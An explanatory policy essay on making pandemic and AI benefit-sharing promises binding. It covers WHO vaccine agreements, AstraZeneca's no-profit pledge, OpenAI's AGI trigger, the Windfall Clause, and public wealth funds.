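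The money has paid for useful work, but nobody has had to deliver the vaccines, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. In that pandemic, WHO eventually delivered 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, but it started in January 2010, when the worst had passed in much of the world. The contracts signed since 2011 should improve on that. By WHO's count, they give it access to about a tenth of future pandemic flu vaccine production.

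The framework covers physical samples but is much less clear about genetic data, and that gap has grown more serious since 2011. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists posting the virus's genetic sequence online, without needing a sample. A company that did the same with a new flu virus could owe WHO nothing under a sample contract.

### A fifth of the next pandemic's vaccines

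The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, is meant to cover other dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). During a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer is to give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of its vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease as it makes them. It must donate at least 10 percent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 percent for WHO at affordable prices. WHO then distributes the products according to risk and need.

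A share of production protects better in a shortage than money does. COVAX's money came too late, but if WHO is entitled to a fifth of each week's output, it doesn't have to wait behind other buyers. A share of production was one of the developing countries' main requests, according to the *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025).

Manufacturers don't owe anyone these doses yet. Governments left the details of the sample-sharing system to a later annex, and the agreement can't take effect until they finish that annex. They missed a deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. The ninth round of talks ended in November without a deal, although the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators plan three more rounds before the Assembly meets in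 May 2027.

Countries negotiating the pathogen-sharing annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement disagree mainly about when a company becomes bound to share benefits. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares two proposals. The African countries want each country or region to keep control of its samples and raw data, and users to accept binding terms before they get access. The European Union wants to build on existing laboratories and databases, with different terms for different users. The EU warns that full obligations from the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and tempt users to bypass the system.

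*Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the EU's chief negotiator has criticized a "transactional approach", and that Indonesia's delegate, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to". By November, Pakistan was making a more practical argument, that countries will share quickly when they can see what they will get in return (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Indonesia's history supports Pakistan's argument.

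James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, an advocacy group, disagrees with both sides about when the obligation should apply. He would impose it when a company asks for approval to sell its product. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) argues that samples give weak leverage because a company can often get the same virus elsewhere, and that tracing which sequence went into which product may be impractical.

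A company can bypass a database but not a regulator. But a regulator that refused a working vaccine during a pandemic would harm its own citizens, and companies know that. The threat to refuse approval is therefore credible only if governments get companies' signatures before a pandemic. It also works best for large markets such as the EU, whose negotiators are the ones resisting standard contracts. The United States, home to Pfizer and Moderna, will not be bound by the agreement, according to the BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*.

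Governments can also stop a company from fulfilling its contract. India held back vaccine exports in 2021, and a company can't hand over a fifth of its doses if its government won't let them leave the country. On export restrictions, the Pandemic Agreement contains little more than a statement that emergency trade measures should be targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary.

### When the pandemic ended at AstraZeneca

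A trigger is the event that brings a promise into force or ends it. The Oxford vaccine shows how much can depend on who decides whether the event has happened.

In April 2020 the University of Oxford said it would offer its COVID-19 technology to manufacturers through non-exclusive, royalty-free licenses. Within weeks it instead gave an exclusive license to AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish drug company. The Gates Foundation had urged Oxford to work with a large company, according to Kaiser Health News. AstraZeneca promised not to profit from the vaccine during the pandemic, and never to profit from it in poorer countries. Halabi and colleagues attribute the promise largely to pressure from the university and its supporters.

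AstraZeneca's promise to sell its COVID-19 vaccine at no profit was valuable. The company let the Serum Institute and others make the vaccine, and about two-thirds of the doses went to low- and lower-middle-income countries. By one estimate, the vaccine saved 6 million lives in its first year. But buyers couldn't easily tell what "no profit" meant. South Africa paid the Serum Institute $5.25 a dose when EU countries were paying about $2.

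In October 2020 the Financial Times reported that AstraZeneca's agreement with Fiocruz, a Brazilian public health institute, set the end of the pandemic at 1 July 2021. The date could move later only if AstraZeneca, acting in good faith, considered that the pandemic was not over.

AstraZeneca waited until 12 November 2021 to say that it would start taking a modest profit on new orders, and it kept its no-profit price for poorer countries. Two weeks later WHO named the Omicron variant, which caused the largest wave of infections up to then, and WHO did not declare the emergency over until May 2023. AstraZeneca still earned far less from COVID-19 vaccines than Pfizer or Moderna, and it is a little unfair that the company that made the best promise is criticized most for how that promise ended. But buyers who had planned on an at-cost price for the whole pandemic had no way to contest the date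 the company chose to end it.

### Who declares AGI

Promises about AI have the same problem in a worse form, because people agree less on what AGI is than on what a pandemic is. The promises in OpenAI's Charter depend on AGI, which OpenAI defines as systems that beat humans at "most economically valuable work". People can disagree about which work counts and how to measure it, and the Charter doesn't say who decides. In 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term".

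OpenAI did settle with Microsoft, where money was at stake, how to decide when AGI has arrived. Their early agreements excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology and let OpenAI's board decide when it had arrived. The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, roughly $100 billion in profits for early investors. In October 2025 they agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft's lawyers had seen that OpenAI shouldn't be the only judge of a trigger that could cost Microsoft billions, but the public has no such agreement with OpenAI about the Charter.

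| Promise | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca's no-profit price (Brazilian agreement) | End of the pandemic | AstraZeneca |
| Pandemic Agreement's 20 percent target | A pandemic emergency | WHO's Director-General |
| OpenAI's promise to help a rival close to AGI | Better-than-even chance of success within two years | Nobody named |
| Extra shares for the OpenAI Foundation | A share price more than ten times higher after 15 years | Investors, through the price |

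An outside judge can be slow. WHO's Director-General consults a committee of experts before declaring an emergency, and in 2014 WHO declared one over Ebola more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak. A share price leaves much less room for dispute, but it doesn't measure whether anyone outside the company has benefited.

A company can also renegotiate a promise before the event that triggers it. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with everything above the cap going to the nonprofit. The pledge looked generous because profits that large seemed unlikely. The 2025 restructuring removed the caps. The nonprofit may have gained from the exchange, since it immediately got shares worth about $130 billion in place of profits that might never have come. But in the negotiation, only two state attorneys general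 represented the people the cap was supposed to benefit.

### A schedule for extraordinary profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a more definite version of the same idea. An AI company would commit now, by contract, to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The share would rise with profit, as in an income tax, but the brackets would be percentages of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Under the paper's illustrative schedule, the company would donate nothing from profits up to 0.1 percent of world product, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world product, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

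O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world product to be $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion), and 20 percent of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10 percent of its profit.

The same schedule gives these results for a world economy of $120 trillion, roughly today's size.

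| Yearly profit | Owed under the clause | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| $200 billion | $0.8 billion | 0.4% |
| $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $5 trillion | $770.8 billion | 15.4% |

A company earning $200 billion would be among the most profitable in history, but it would owe less than the $1 billion that the OpenAI Foundation planned to invest in its first full year. At $1.2 trillion, it would owe slightly more than the Gates Foundation spends. The clause is meant for extreme profits and would do very little for global health in the next few years.

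The low cost is deliberate. In 2019, O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company with a 1 percent chance of reaching such profits by 2060, and put the expected cost of signing at about $650 million in present value. That was about 60 percent more than Gilead, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave that year. (At the 10 percent discount rate they cite, the cost is closer to $1 billion, which doesn't change the argument.) They also needed to show that directors could legally sign. American courts judge a corporate gift by what the directors knew when they made it, so signing could be reasonable even if the company later owed a very large sum, as can happen with stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later earned him over $5 billion, but they were reasonable pay for running a company worth $100 million at the time.

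The same logic explains why signing gets harder as a windfall becomes more likely. A company that thinks it has a 20 percent chance of a windfall faces 20 times the expected cost of one that thinks it has a 1 percent chance, and investors who have paid for that chance will object. No leading developer has publicly adopted a Windfall Clause, including OpenAI, where O'Keefe went to work. A signatory would also have to compete with companies that had promised nothing, though the clause should do little to slow it down before profits are enormous, because it costs almost nothing until then.

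O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about evasion. A company can shrink its profit by spending revenue on more computers or by booking earnings in a subsidiary that never signed. An AI developer could be worth trillions of dollars and report a loss every year, in which case its shareholders would get very rich and the clause would pay nothing.

The proposal also leaves open who would hand out the money. It calls for distributors that are effective, accountable and legitimate, and for an arrangement that developers feel comfortable with. The last condition would give developers a say over the recipients, and WHO's experience with its donors suggests how developers might use that influence.

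### Chips, models or money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three ways to share AI's benefits between countries.

Countries could get the resources to build AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Something similar happened in global health when Indian companies learned to make HIV drugs, and this approach gave poor countries the most independence. Powerful states are also most likely to block this route. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and Dennis and colleagues warn that spreading the ability to build dangerous systems could make everyone less safe.

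It is faster and cheaper to widen access to finished systems through apps, paid services for software developers or openly released models. Horizon 1000's clinics in Rwanda are an example. Companies have their own reasons to widen access, so the extra effort may be redundant. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries when the report came out. But companies can withdraw or reprice what they offer, unless they release the model itself.

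Transferring money, whether as cash, shares in AI companies or payments into a global fund, lets recipients decide what they need. A health ministry, for example, could use it to hire midwives. Dennis and colleagues think competing interests could make any of these routes intractable. Money looks the hardest to obtain, since the giver gains no customers and no influence over how people use the technology.

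Dennis and colleagues also warn that states could use shared AI to coerce the countries that come to depend on it, a risk most benefit pledges ignore. A government that hosts a leading developer could threaten to cut off a poorer country's hospitals in a trade dispute. For now, they recommend low-risk steps, such as paying for digital infrastructure, and a forum where poorer countries can negotiate the rest. The advice is sensible, but WHO's members have had such a forum for a much narrower question since 2025 and have not finished negotiating.

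### Funds owned by the public

If companies won't sign away future profits, governments could take a share by law. In a 2021 essay, Altman proposed taxing large American companies 2.5 percent of their market value every year, payable in shares, and dividing the proceeds among all adult citizens. At the price of its November offering, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.4 trillion, so this tax would take about $35 billion of its shares a year. The Windfall Clause would take nothing until Anthropic's yearly profit passed about $120 billion. Companies also couldn't avoid a tax on market value by reporting no profit.

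OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 and proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. It did not specify how much AI companies should pay in. Public ownership is now plausible in the United States, where the government converted grants to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10 percent in 2025.

Alaska offers a working precedent. It has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half to help close a budget deficit, and politicians have fought over the money ever since. The fund has survived and still pays residents, but their right to vote in state elections didn't fully protect their dividend.

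People in Malawi would have no vote over an American AI fund and, under present proposals, no share in it. This is the best argument for the Windfall Clause over a tax. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall, but point out that a contract between a company and its chosen distributors can cross borders. *Democratising AI* (2023) likewise presents the clause as a middle way in case taxes fall short. It adds that foreigners have a claim to the benefits because the models learned from centuries of writing and art, not all of it made by Americans.

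Governments could combine the two approaches. A national fund could assign a fixed share of its holdings, say a tenth, to international bodies such as the Global Fund, much as the Pandemic Agreement sets aside a tenth of production as a donation. Legislators could still reverse this, and the sharp fall in aid budgets since 2023 suggests they would probably try.

### What would make a company sign

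Flu vaccine makers signed contracts with WHO because they wanted the viruses. AI developers already have most of the text on the internet, but they have very little recorded speech in many African and Indian languages. Speakers of those languages may be in a stronger position than Indonesia was, because a flu virus soon turns up in other countries, while a developer can't get thousands of hours of speech in a rural dialect from anyone else.

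The Gates Foundation and Anthropic plan to make their data on African languages open to all developers. That will help small local companies, which could not afford to negotiate for it, but it also gives the largest developers, without charge, the one thing they might have paid for. A license could instead let small companies and researchers use the recordings for free and require any developer above a certain revenue to offer its service in that language at a capped price for a set number of years. Such a license would be difficult to enforce because it is hard to prove which data went into a model, the same problem Love describes with viruses.

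Binding terms may be easier to secure from the buyer's side, because a health ministry knows which AI tool it is paying for and can refuse to renew. The AI Commons for Global Health could add a standard contract to its buying guidance, with the price and notice terms that Rwanda's clinics need and an arbitrator the company doesn't choose. A developer might refuse these terms to one ministry, but if 20 governments used the same contract, refusing would mean giving up 20 countries to its competitors.
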